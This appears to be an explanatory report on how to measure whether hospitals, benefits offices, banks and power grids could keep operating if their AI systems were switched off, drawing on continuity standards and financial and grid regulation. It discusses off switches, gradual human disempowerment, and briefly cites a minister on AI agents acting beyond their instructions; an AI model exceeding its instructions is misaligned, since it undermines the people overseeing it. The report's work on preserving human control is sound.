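# Measuring a society's ability to operate without its AI systems

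## What it means to operate without AI, and why anyone would measure it

A society's ability to operate without its AI systems is the amount of essential work that people in its hospitals, banks, utilities and government offices could still do if those systems stopped. This differs from how well those places work today and how quickly their engineers can get a crashed computer running again, both of which organisations commonly measure. Very few could say how much of their service they could still provide if they decided to do without AI for a year or permanently.

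Heart monitoring in a hospital shows the difference. Telemetry technicians sit at banks of screens, watch the heart rhythms of patients elsewhere in the building, and alert the bedside nurse when a rhythm turns dangerous. In November 2026 Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center, a large hospital in Ohio, was phasing out dozens of these technicians and replacing them with AI, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*. (The hospital's own spokesperson spoke of upgraded monitoring technology that brings data closer to the bedside, so it is unclear how much of the new equipment is AI.)

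Suppose a hospital made such a change two years ago, and this morning it switches the software off because doctors have caught it missing dangerous rhythms. The bedside monitors still work, but their alarms now go straight to nurses who each have several other patients. Many of the alarms are false, since a loose electrode can look like a stopped heart, and the technicians who could tell the two apart at a glance have taken other jobs. The hospital can probably get through the day by pulling nurses off other duties. It is much less clear whether it can get through the month, or ever restore the monitoring room.

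### Switching off, carrying on, rebuilding

That morning involves three separate abilities, and arguments about control over AI often run them together.

The authority to switch AI off, which gets most of the attention, means having both the right to do it and a switch that works. Some hospitals now design an AI tool's off switch before they launch the tool. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) gives Parkview Health, an American hospital group, as the leading example. Governments may have less power than hospitals to switch AI off. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of an AI system.

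The ability to carry on matters in the hours and weeks after somebody has used the switch. It depends on the fallback, which is the arrangement that takes over when AI is unavailable. A fallback may be people, older software or another AI system, and only the first two can show how well a service would run without AI. At Parkview, for example, clinicians can open a read-only copy of a patient's record, on a phone if need be, when the main record system or the hospital network is down. This backup is AI-powered, according to the headline of Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*. It may work very well in a cyberattack, but a hospital that relied on it while testing how staff cope without AI would get the wrong result. Such a test should measure residual human capacity, which is the amount and quality of a service that people could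 deliver now, using only tools without AI.

Rebuilding is slower and depends partly on people outside the organisation. To restore its monitoring room, the hospital would need to recruit technicians, find someone to train them, buy back the screens and rewrite the procedures. It would also compete for recruits with every other hospital that had made the same decision. Nobody knows how long this would take for a whole society. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a model in which a decade of delegation takes centuries of practice to undo, but this result comes from the model's equations and has not been observed.

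An organisation can have any of these abilities without the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a civilisational catastrophe, describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Conversely, a tax office may have plenty of staff who could assess returns by hand but no way to turn off the AI feature a supplier has built into its software.

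### Outages, changes of supplier and reversals

How much human capacity a service needs depends on why the AI is gone and for how long. An outage is a loss that everyone expects to be temporary. In June 2026 a directive from US President Donald Trump forced the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its model Fable 5. Anthropic could not cleanly separate American users from the rest, so it withdrew the model worldwide and restored it when the government lifted the restriction. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a post by the software vendor Lumenova AI, relays this account from the *Financial Times*. Soon afterwards Washington held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for twelve days, and British users got it on the American timetable, as Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) recorded. Users could wait out both episodes, and most could presumably use an older or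 rival model in the meantime.

Replacing one supplier's AI system with another's does not reduce reliance on AI, though it can look like a retreat from it. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reported in November 2026 that American health systems were dropping AI tools, including a virtual navigator and cameras meant to detect falls. Some tools had failed because patients ignored them. Others had become redundant because Epic, which supplies many hospitals with their record systems, now offered the same functions. Neither case shows that hospitals can go back to working without AI, because they lost nothing by giving up the tools patients ignored, and Epic's products, rather than people, took over the work of the redundant ones.

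A reversal is a lasting, deliberate withdrawal of AI from a service or a whole sector. A permanent cut-off imposed from abroad would make the same demands on staff, even though nobody at home had chosen it. Such a cut-off is more likely than it used to be. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (University of Surrey, 2026) treats Washington's demonstrated power to withdraw models as a threat to British critical infrastructure.

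A service can pass tests for an outage and a change of supplier and still be unable to manage a reversal. As an invented example, suppose the monitoring room has four seats, occupied day and night in twelve-hour shifts, which makes 8 shifts a day and 56 a week. The hospital still employs eight nurses who know the work, and each can take on one extra shift a week.

- In a 24-hour outage test, eight nurses cover eight shifts and every seat has somebody in it. The hospital passes.
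- In a supplier test, a competitor's software takes over within a day, and the same nurses cover the gap. The hospital passes again.
- In a reversal, the room needs 56 shifts every week and the nurses can supply 8, or one seventh. At three shifts a week each, the hospital would need 19 full-time technicians. It has none.

The trouble would start on the second day. An outage plan can rely on overtime, postponed work and goodwill because the AI is coming back. Without a return date, the plan would have no staff. Repeating the 24-hour test every year would not reveal this problem, at least until the eight nurses began to retire.

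### Why the capacity needs a direct test

One reason to measure a society's ability to operate without AI is that an off switch is less useful without that ability. Roughly speaking, an organisation will switch an AI system off only when it expects more harm from leaving the system on (*H*) than from turning it off (*C*). If practised staff can take over, *C* is small and managers can act on a modest suspicion. If the service would collapse, *C* is enormous and managers will tolerate almost any harm from the system. Suppose a hospital's monitoring software has started to miss one dangerous heart rhythm in 50, but staff working without it would miss one in 10. The hospital will leave the faulty software running, and will be right to, so the patients don't benefit from a working off switch or from the director's authority to use it.

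Managers also have to know roughly what *C* is, because a director who overestimates it will tolerate a dangerous system that the staff could have replaced, and one who underestimates it will switch the system off and only then learn that *C* is higher than expected.

*C* is very hard to see while the AI is working. The hospital's records show how many rhythms the staff and the software caught between them, and that figure can stay level or improve while the staff's share of it shrinks. Organisation charts don't show *C* either. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), a study of how working with AI changes people, points out that somebody can remain formally "in the loop" while their practical capacity to supervise, contest or recover changes.

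Engineers have known a version of this for over forty years. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that in industrial process control, automation can expand the problems of the human operator that designers hoped to eliminate. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of leftover tasks, including responsibility for abnormal conditions. But Bainbridge also observed that physical skills deteriorate without use (quoted on the aviation site Inner Airmanship, 2018). So the operator must step in at the hardest moments with the least practice, and the more advanced the control system, the more may depend on that person. Bainbridge's operator at least still had a position in the control room, while the Springfield hospital is removing the equivalent position.

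Ordinary records, such as staff lists and training records, can hint at whether people could still do their jobs without AI, but they cannot confirm it. To find out, somebody has to take the AI away under controlled conditions and see what people can do.

For many uses of AI, there is no need to preserve the ability to work without it. Societies give up old methods all the time, and keeping them alive costs money. Nobody tests whether a city could go back to horses, and no public interest requires an office to preserve its ability to take minutes by hand. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* states that the goal is to keep the capacities a role still requires, not to make people as independent of AI as possible. The case for preserving the ability is stronger for a critical service, one whose loss would quickly cause serious harm to the public. Governments also now accept that there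 may be an urgent reason to withdraw AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament in October 2026 that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, sets out the plans). Containing such an incident could well mean turning the agents off, possibly in many organisations on the same day.

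### From one hospital to a society

A hospital that fails a test of operating without AI can borrow technicians from the next town, unless every hospital in the country fails too. A country could reach that point without anyone deciding that it should, through a long series of purchases that each made sense.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of worry its best-known form in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over the systems that run a society, and that this erosion could end in an existential catastrophe. Their scenario requires only that present trends and incentives continue, without a sudden leap in capability or a hostile AI. They called for more data, among other things.

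*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the argument. It examines the scenario along with a similar one and finds that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. The case for measuring residual human capacity does not depend on that assumption. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, hospitals could still replace technicians with products already on the market, and human capacity would keep shrinking.

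Kulveit and colleagues were also writing about influence, which differs from the ability to do the work. A parliament could keep all its powers over AI in a country where nobody can run a payments desk by hand, but those powers would then be hard to use. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", whatever right of withdrawal people hold on paper.

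### Borrowing from business continuity

Business continuity is the profession with the most useful tools for this. Its practitioners plan and rehearse how an organisation will keep delivering its important services, at an acceptable level, through a fire, a strike or a computer failure.

Business continuity planning starts with a business impact analysis. Staff list the organisation's activities and ask what harm would follow if each one stopped for an hour, a day or a week. They also note which people, premises, systems and suppliers each activity needs. A hospital would rank heart monitoring near the top because harm can occur within minutes, while billing can wait for days. Planners then set a minimum service level for each activity, which is the least output and quality they will accept during a disruption, and a limit on how long the activity may stay below it.

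An exercise then checks whether the plan works. In the simplest kind, managers talk through an imagined failure. In a live exercise, staff do the work under the conditions in the plan. An AI-off exercise is a planned test in which a team does its real or simulated work with AI disabled.

Most of this also applies to AI, but "recovery" has a different meaning. In a continuity plan for a computer failure, it normally means that the system comes back. After a reversal, the AI system does not come back, so the service recovers only when people can run it at its minimum level without AI. A hospital could follow its continuity plan fully without checking whether people could do this.

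### Whether any government publishes a measure

As of early December 2026, no government appears to publish a measure of residual human capacity for its critical services. This is hard to confirm, and regulators may hold confidential results. But Britain has published a series of official documents on AI over the past year, and the measure does not appear where one would expect it.

In February 2026, the minister Ian Murray was asked whether there was a register of AI systems across government. He pointed to published records of the algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). Such a register would help an auditor get started, but it doesn't show how many people could do the same work without the tools. Narayan's statement in October was about resilience to AI risks. It covered the testing of new models,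 plans for incidents involving AI agents, and pilot schemes that had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software. It did not mention running any service without AI, and the pilots, if anything, give government one more job that depends on AI.

The closest thing to a measure is a review the Cabinet Office ordered in the summer, after the Fable 5 episode. According to Lumenova AI, its economic half examines what British firms lose by going a few weeks without a new frontier model while competitors abroad use it, and its security half examines whether foreign users of the model could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone patches them. Both questions are about lacking the newest model, which is different from a hospital having no model at all. The review was due to finish within weeks, and the government does not seem to have published the result.

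International rankings have tended to measure readiness to adopt AI rather than the ability to operate without it. Until its 2025 edition, the *Government AI Readiness Index* (2026) focused on how ready governments were to implement AI in public services, and a country could score well while losing the staff who knew how to manage without it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants ministers to address the missing power to halt AI deployment, but none of the ten gaps it lists covers how a hospital or a bank would operate the day after a halt.

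## Setting the test: which services, how much of them, and for how long

Before testing whether services can run without AI, testers must decide which services to test, how well each must perform to pass, which AI systems to switch off, and for how long. If any of these choices is too lenient, a service can pass without the test showing anything about what people can do on their own.

Managers should set the pass mark before they assess their staff. If they count the remaining staff first, they will be tempted to pick whatever level those people can manage. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) refers to delivery "at predefined capacity" in its definition of business continuity, as quoted on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Business continuity* page. Under ISO's guidelines on business impact analysis, as summarised in iTeh Standards' *Security and resilience*, planners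 set time limits for the priority activities before they identify the resources.

An imaginary benefits office, for example, receives 10,000 claims a day. AI settles 8,500 of them, and 60 staff handle the rest. On a normal day, 3,000 of the claims are urgent because the claimant has no other money for food or rent. The office's minimum service level is to settle those 3,000, and service can stay below that level for 14 days before claimants suffer serious harm.

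### Which services

Banking rules offer a way to draw up the list. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British banks and insurers, and its *SS1/21 Operational resilience* (2021) explains how they should identify their "important business services". Such a service delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm, and its disruption could endanger the firm or the country's financial stability. The PRA expects firms to keep the list fairly short and review it at least once a year. An internal function such as payroll does not qualify on its own. But if a listed service depends on an internal step, the firm has to count that step as part of the service. For example, if a bank's risk department must clear a trade before the bank can execute it, the bank must include that clearance.

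A government could borrow most of this, as long as it considered harm to the public instead of danger to the firm. The rule about internal steps is especially worth keeping. Without it, the benefits office could list "paying claims" and show that its payments team works well without AI. It could leave out the software that reads claimants' medical letters, even though no claim would reach the payments team if that software stopped.

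### How much, and how well

ISO calls the minimum service level the minimum business continuity objective. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary quotes the definition as the minimum level of services or products "that is acceptable to the organisation" for achieving its objectives during a disruption. A public service should not decide for itself what is acceptable, since an office short of money may accept poor service.

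A better starting point is what happens to users. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), written for insurers, separates inconvenience, which is brief and costs the customer nothing, from harm, where the disruption is prolonged or costs customers money. It suggests combining these grades with the percentage of customers affected. By that standard, a claimant whose change of address goes unrecorded for a month suffers an inconvenience, while one who misses a rent payment suffers harm. The office's minimum therefore refers to urgent claims. If it were only "3,000 claims a day", staff could pass the test by settling the simplest 3,000 while people with no money for food waited.

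The minimum also needs an error limit. Without one, the test would measure only speed, and 60 people could get through any number of claims by approving all of them. The limit is hard to set because if the office requires the accuracy it gets from AI, people may fail a test that they would also have failed before the AI arrived.

The limit should be set at the point where a wrong decision does more damage than a late one. The PRA notes that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot be sure its data are sound. The benefits office probably needs two limits. It should set a tight limit on wrongful refusals, because one can leave somebody without food through a long appeal. It can tolerate more wrongful approvals in an emergency, since these cost public money and the office can recover some of it later.

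Timing can make the same minimum easy or hard to meet. The PRA wants its limits to hold at peak times as well as in normal circumstances. If a large local employer closes, the office might receive 5,000 urgent claims in a day. A test in a quiet week in August would not show whether the office could cope with that.

### What to switch off

The easiest test is to remove one supplier's AI, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026. The benefits office would probably move to a rival's model within days, and its 60 staff might do nothing differently all week. The test would usefully measure substitutability, meaning how easily the office can replace a supplier, but it might reveal little about how the office would work without AI.

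A stricter test removes all generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The office cannot switch to a rival chatbot, so the test suits a scenario in which a government orders a halt to advanced models in general. Older machine learning, software that learns its rules from past data, would keep running. Suppose the office uses a generative model to read claims and an older statistical model to score each one for fraud. If the test turns off only the generative model, staff would still see the fraud scores, which may help them work quickly.

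Switching off all machine learning comes closest to measuring how much people can still do themselves. Staff would keep their databases, their calculators and any software whose rules people wrote by hand. A full switch-off is much more work to arrange, because someone has to find every machine-learning feature, including those that suppliers have built into ordinary products. It can also be unrealistic, since a country that withdrew AI from benefits decisions would be very unlikely to give up spam filters. A tester can reasonably leave a few such tools on, provided the published result lists them, because otherwise "passed with AI off" could mean something different in every office.

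The test should also cover contractors. The PRA expects a bank to stay within its limits whether or not it relies on third parties. If a benefits office switched off its own AI and sent the urgent claims to an outside firm, it would be testing that firm, which may well use the same model.

The tester does not need to specify why the AI is unavailable or how likely that is. The PRA tells firms to ignore both the cause and the probability of a disruption when they set their limits. This advice suits AI well because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a government will withdraw AI systems. The cause matters only because it determines which fallbacks still work, and a clear statement of what is unavailable covers that.

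### How long users can wait

ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, supplies two measures of time. (A third edition is in preparation. ISO has it at the committee-draft stage, and it will replace the edition of 2019.)

The maximum tolerable period of disruption is how long a service can be unavailable before the adverse effects become unacceptable. For urgent claims at the benefits office, it is 14 days. The recovery time objective is the period after an incident within which the organisation must resume the service or activity, or recover the resources it needs. This must be shorter than the maximum tolerable period, according to a note to the 2012 definition quoted in BCMpedia's *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*. The office might choose ten days, which leaves a margin of four days.

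Impact tolerance, the equivalent in British financial regulation, is the most disruption to an important service that a firm may allow. It must include a length of time. It can also include a volume, so a bank might decide never to fall below a certain percentage of normal capacity for more than a day. To find the limit, a firm can imagine the service being unavailable for increasingly long periods until the damage would endanger the firm or the financial system. If the danger begins at five days, the tolerance must lie within five days. Banks are legally required to stay within the tolerances they set, but the method would work just as well for rent arrears.

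All of these are limits or targets. An organisation can set a recovery time objective of ten days without any evidence that it could recover in a hundred. A pass mark therefore also needs an estimate of how long recovery would really take, to compare with the limit.

Supply-chain researchers have worked out how to make that comparison. For *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2015), Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues spent three years with Ford, which had lost production of one of its most profitable lines after floods in Thailand hit a supplier's supplier. They gave each site in the supply chain a time to recover, the time it would need to return to full function after a disruption. Their model then simulated the loss of each site in turn for that long and calculated how much production Ford would lose even if it responded as well as it could.

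Suppliers tended to be optimistic about their own recovery, so the researchers added a measure that did not rely on the suppliers' word. This measure, time to survive, is the longest the whole system can run without loss while a given site is out of action. It depends on stocks and alternative sources, which the model could include. If a part has a time to survive of ten weeks and the supplier promises recovery in one, the supplier can be badly wrong without much consequence. Ford needs to question the promise closely when the time to survive is only two days.

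Both definitions need adjusting for a service that has lost its AI. The benefits office's time to survive ends when claimants come to serious harm, whereas Ford's ended with the first lost output. The office's time to recover ends when people working without AI can settle 3,000 urgent claims a day, rather than when a site is back to full function, as at Ford. The office fails the test if its time to recover is longer than its time to survive.

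Ford's experience also suggests where to begin. Its managers thought a conventional risk analysis of more than 4,000 supplier sites would take two or three years and be out of date by the time it was finished. Sorting the sites by time to survive showed them which needed attention first. When the researchers ran the full model on 4,534 sites, they found that disruption at 2,773 of them would not affect production, while disruption at 408 would have a very large effect. Some of the biggest exposures were parts on which Ford spent relatively little. A government with thousands of services could sort them by how long the public could do without each, and demand good evidence about recovery only where that time is short.

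The measure has since had some success outside Ford. In February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague used these concepts to forecast that the disruption from Covid-19 would peak in mid-March and force factories in America and Europe to slow or close. Press reports in the week of 16 March supported the forecast, according to Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026).

Sorting services by time to survive works less well when the AI is not coming back. A country might manage for a year without tax inspectors, so tax inspection would rank low. But if training new inspectors takes three years, the country would spend two years without inspectors it needs. Ford could usually ignore parts with a long time to survive because factories tend to reopen within months. Professions can take much longer to rebuild, so a government would also need at least a rough estimate of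 recovery time for services with a long time to survive.

Ford could also lengthen its time to survive by holding more stock, and the benefits office could lengthen its own by paying existing claimants last month's amount until it caught up. This is a good plan for an outage, but in a reversal it only postpones when people must make the decisions.

The 14 days could also shrink, because the figure depends on claimants being able to borrow from a bank or turn to a food charity in the meantime. If the bank and the charity lose their AI on the same day, claimants may be in trouble within a week. The PRA asks banks to consider the failure of related services when they set their tolerances. Testers of AI dependence have even more reason to do this, since many services may rely on the same few models.

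### How long the AI stays away

The length of the absence is a separate choice from the 14 days, and their interaction is easy to miss.

Turning the AI off for an hour is safe and takes few resources. It tests whether the off switch works and whether staff know where the forms are, but not whether they can process claims without the AI. The benefits office receives about 1,250 claims in one hour of an eight-hour day, and staff could leave all of them in the queue for the AI to clear that evening.

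A three-day test is more demanding, because staff get tired and a backlog builds up. But the office could settle no urgent claims for three days, switch the AI back on, and still be well within the 14 days that claimants can bear. If the only requirement is that service returns before serious harm begins, an office cannot fail a test shorter than its time to survive. A three-day test is useful only if somebody records how many urgent claims people settle each day, and their error rate, and compares both with the minimum.

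A three-month test would show the reliance on overtime that the monitoring room's 24-hour test missed, and some staff would fall ill or resign during it. But no minister is likely to let a real benefits office run without AI for that long as an experiment. A tester would have to measure a few days of work at a pace staff could sustain, then project the results over three months using what is known about absence and turnover.

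A permanent absence also requires recruitment and training, and nobody can test it directly. Its pass mark differs from a recovery time objective, which requires the office to reach 3,000 urgent claims a day by a deadline. For a permanent absence, the office must reach that number within 14 days and then stay there. An office that reached it on day nine by cancelling all leave, but slipped back on day 40, would have met its ten-day objective and failed the test.

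### Adding up the shortfall

Two services can recover on the same day after doing very different amounts of damage on the way. Earthquake researchers have a formula for the difference. Bruneau and colleagues proposed it in 2003, and *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) gives it in this form:

$$R = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} [100 - Q(t)]\,dt$$

*Q(t)* is the quality of the service at time *t*, as a percentage. The disruption begins at *t₀*, and the service fully recovers at *t₁*. The area between the 100% line and the curve *Q(t)* from *t₀* to *t₁* is often called resilience loss.

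Suppose a service falls to 40% of its minimum level and recovers to that minimum at a constant rate over 30 days. The shortfall starts at 60 percentage points and shrinks to zero, so it averages 30 points. Over 30 days, that adds up to 900 percent-days, or nine full days of minimum service. For an office that must settle at least 3,000 urgent claims a day, that is 27,000 claims not settled on time.

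The total has to be read alongside other figures. A complete stop for nine days also loses 900 percent-days, as does running 10% short for 90 days, but claimants would experience these very differently. The depth of the fall isn't enough either. *Resilience as a Dynamical Property of Risk Trajectories in CPSoS* (2026) points out that the worst moment of a disruption shows neither how long it lasts nor its cumulative effect. A review, *Network resilience* (2020), describes a stricter approach based on the probability that a system will stay within two limits, one on the initial loss and one on the time to full recovery. The benefits office could set both kinds of limit, such as never handling fewer than 1,000 urgent claims a day and returning to 3,000 within 14 days.

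Whoever sets the test also has to choose what counts as 100%. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) measures the loss against a reference curve of expected performance. If the benefits office used its normal output with AI as the reference, staff who settled exactly 3,000 claims a day would add 70 percent-days of loss every day, even though they met the minimum. The minimum is the better reference for judging whether people can keep a critical service going.

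Losing AI could also change the number of claims the office receives. Some claimants presumably use AI to fill in the forms, and without it they might apply late or telephone instead. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* adapts the formula to compare the service delivered with the service demanded at each moment, and the office would need that version.

The formula works less well for a reversal, because *t₁* may never arrive. If the office settles permanently at 90% of its minimum, the loss grows by 10 percent-days every day. In that case the tester should report the level at which the service settles, and use the total only for the transition.

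### A national pass mark with numbers

Britain will soon have a pass mark of this kind for recovering from a nationwide power failure. From 31 December 2026, the Electricity System Restoration Standard will require the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public corporation, to be able to restore 60% of electricity demand in every region within 24 hours of such a failure, and all demand within five days.

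BEIS, then the government's business and energy department, announced the standard in April 2021 in *Introducing a new 'Electricity System Restoration Standard'*. An industry task group had weighed the cost of faster restoration against the risk of an event that is unlikely but very damaging, and has never happened in Great Britain. The department issued the binding direction that October, according to NESO's *GC0156*.

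Because the test sets specific numbers, readers can calculate how much electricity a country could lose and still pass, and can dispute the numbers if that seems too much. Suppose the whole country had no power for 24 hours, then 60% of demand until the end of the fifth day, then full supply. The loss would be 100 percent-days on the first day and 40 on each of the next four, for a total of 260, or 2.6 days' worth of electricity.

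The regional condition matters because a national average can hide a failed region. Britain has seven restoration regions. If they all used the same amount of power, six could be at 70% while the seventh had none, and the national figure would still be 60%. A national average for benefits offices working without AI could hide the same problem.

Nobody can black out the country to check compliance, so the evidence is indirect. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft, reports that the owners of 60 of the 72 gigawatts of generating capacity under NESO agreements had confirmed that by the deadline their plants would be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power. NESO has also tested individual power stations and had its control-room engineers rehearse on simulators.

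The estimate of restoration time comes from a model that assumes the first block of customers gets power back within two and a half hours and further blocks follow every ten minutes on average. It also assumes a 2% chance that any generating set fails and a 5% chance that an attempt to reconnect a block fails. Reconnecting blocks every ten minutes, which is faster than network companies have formally been required to, would improve restoration times by about a third. In NESO's risk register, the risk that the assumptions no longer hold and make the reported times inaccurate scores four out of five for both likelihood and impact. A staff shortage scores three for likelihood and four for impact.

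The regulator, Ofgem, concluded in its *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026) that NESO had put the necessary capabilities in place to a high standard but could have done some of the work faster. One supporting change to the grid's technical rules will not reach Ofgem for a decision until late spring 2027, but NESO does not consider the delay critical.

The risk register also has an entry about working without software. NESO has ordered a tool to help its engineers choose a restoration strategy under pressure, and according to the draft, delays could leave them relying on manual processes at the end of 2026. The register rates the likelihood of this at four out of five and the impact at one. The low impact score makes sense while the engineers still train without the tool, but NESO would need to reassess it after they had used the tool for a few years.

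## What banks and infrastructure operators must already test

Banks and power companies already have to test whether they can keep operating when something fails. None of the main rules requires a test with AI switched off, but most are broad enough to allow one, and a supervisor could order one without a new law.

A hypothetical bank illustrates what such a test should find. The bank handles 200,000 payments a day. An AI model checks them all for fraud and passes 2,000 doubtful ones to 40 investigators, who can each check 50 a day. If the model stopped, the bank could return to its old screening program, which uses hand-written rules. That program is cruder and would flag 20,000 payments a day. Checking them would take 400 investigators, ten times as many as the bank has. The bank's impact tolerance for payments is two days.

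In Britain, this bank would have to follow the PRA's SS1/21 and the matching rules in *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which looks after customers and markets. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to finish the mapping and testing the FCA requires, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and CPS 230, a standard from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), took effect in July 2025. The Basel Committee, an international forum of bank supervisors, published its principles for operational resilience in 2021. For electricity, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that are mandatory in the United States and much of Canada.

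| Rules | Who must comply | What they must test, and how often | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA and FCA | British banks, building societies, insurers and larger investment firms; under the FCA's rules, also exchanges and payment firms | Each important service against its impact tolerance, regularly and after major changes | A written self-assessment that the board approves |
| DORA | Most financial firms in the EU | Continuity plans and the IT behind critical functions, every year; exit plans, at no fixed interval; simulated attacks on selected firms, every three years | Test results and repair plans; authorities get a summary of the simulated attacks |
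| CPS 230 | Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees | All critical operations, through a programme with an exercise every year | Test results, and internal audit's reports to the board |
| Basel principles | Banks whose national supervisors apply them | Critical operations in severe but plausible scenarios, at no fixed interval | Whatever the national supervisor requests |
| NERC standards | Transmission operators and the regional coordinators above them | Restoration training every year; self-starting generators every three years; the restoration plan every five | Dated records for auditors |

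### The bank picks the scenario

The British rules come close to covering the loss of AI. The FCA requires a firm to identify the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each important service. It also lists scenarios that a firm should consider, including the loss of key people, a supplier's service or underlying technology, which certainly includes an AI model used to detect fraud.

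Whether a bank has to test for the loss of an AI model depends on what counts as plausible. A firm only has to stay within its tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios, and it picks the scenarios itself. Since Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, no bank can easily dismiss the loss of one supplier's model. But a bank could still argue that losing every model for months is too far-fetched to test.

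A bank that accepts the scenario can also run a test that misses the shortage. The FCA lets firms test on paper, in a simulation or on live systems. On paper, 40 trained investigators and an old screening program look like an adequate fallback, because nobody has to count how many payments they get through. The bank may also test a flu outbreak among the investigators separately from the loss of the model, so it doesn't find out whether it could cope with both at once.

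Under SS1/21, the PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as a good reason for failing to stay within a tolerance, but it accepts that rapid technological change may be one, since resilience can take time to improve. A bank that replaced most of its investigators with AI last year might claim this allowance, though that would be a generous reading because the bank chose the change. The PRA would in any case expect a plan with dates for fixing the problem.

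The records may be more useful than the tests. A firm must write down and justify the assumptions behind its scenarios, keep each version for at least six years and give it to the FCA on request. The FCA could therefore find out which banks' tests assumed that AI would stay available, without writing a new rule. The public would probably learn only the general pattern, as in March 2026, when the FCA published examples of good and poor practice from firms' self-assessments (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience*, 2026).

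Many banks may have little to put in those records. According to the consultancy KPMG (2026), over 90% of bank executives believe they could cope with a major AI disruption, but around half have run only one scenario test for it and more than a quarter have run none. KPMG advises banks on such matters. Its statement doesn't define an AI disruption, so some of the executives may have been thinking of an attack by criminals using AI rather than the loss of their own AI systems.

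### Leaving a supplier

DORA requires a financial firm to have an exit plan for any outside IT service that supports a critical function. The firm must test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must show how the firm would move the service to another provider or bring it in-house.

For the invented bank, this would be a serious test of substitutability. But the bank could meet the duty by switching to a rival's fraud model, or by downloading an open model and running it on its own servers. The second option would count as bringing the service in-house, even though the investigators would still check only the 2,000 payments that a model had picked out.

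Exit plans also tend to assume an orderly departure. Under DORA, contracts for critical functions must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running. This helps if a supplier doubles its prices, but would be little use if a government ordered the supplier to cut off foreign customers, as happened in June 2026.

The yearly tests required by DORA mostly cover computer systems. The Act lists vulnerability scans, performance tests and penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break in. It also lists scenario-based tests, which a bank could use to try working without AI, but a bank could comply for years without doing so.

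The Basel principles are broader and less demanding. They recommend that banks consider in their continuity scenarios whether another supplier could take over a service, or whether the bank could bring it back in-house. A national supervisor could base an AI-off exercise on that recommendation, but the principles do not require one.

CPS 230 is the financial standard most likely to expose the shortage of investigators. An institution must set limits on the length of a disruption and on lost data, and it must also set the minimum service level it would maintain while using alternative arrangements. If the invented bank were Australian, it would have to commit to a figure, such as checking 15,000 flagged payments a day, but its investigators would manage only 2,000 in an exercise with the old program.

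The bank could avoid this by naming a second AI model as its alternative arrangement. However, APRA can require an institution to include a scenario that APRA chooses in its testing programme. If APRA required every institution it supervises to test a scenario in which no AI is available, each would have to find out what its staff can do without it.

### Practising on the power grid

North American grid rules require more direct tests of people. After a blackout, engineers rebuild the network in stages, beginning with generators that can start without outside electricity. NERC's standards require control-room staff to train for this every year and each regional coordinator to run two drills, exercises or simulations a year. Owners of the self-starting generators must show that the machines start. Few banks give staff such regular practice at checking payments without software.

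A separate standard covers the loss of a control centre. The operator must be able to move to a backup within two hours. Once a year, staff carry out the move and demonstrate the backup for at least two continuous hours. The two sites must not depend on each other, but the standard doesn't prevent both from using the same company's AI to forecast demand. If they did, the AI would still be running during the yearly test, so the test could succeed without showing whether the engineers could forecast demand themselves.

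NERC's training standard is unusual because it produces evidence about individual operators. A company must list the real-time tasks that keep the grid reliable and verify that each operator can do the ones assigned to them. It only has to verify this once for each task, unless the task changes. When AI changes a task, the company has six months to check its operators on the new version, but it doesn't have to recheck them on the old version, which they would use if they had to work without the AI.

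### AI in control systems

In December 2025, the American and Australian government cybersecurity bodies CISA and ASD's ACSC joined seven partner agencies in publishing guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. They warned that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

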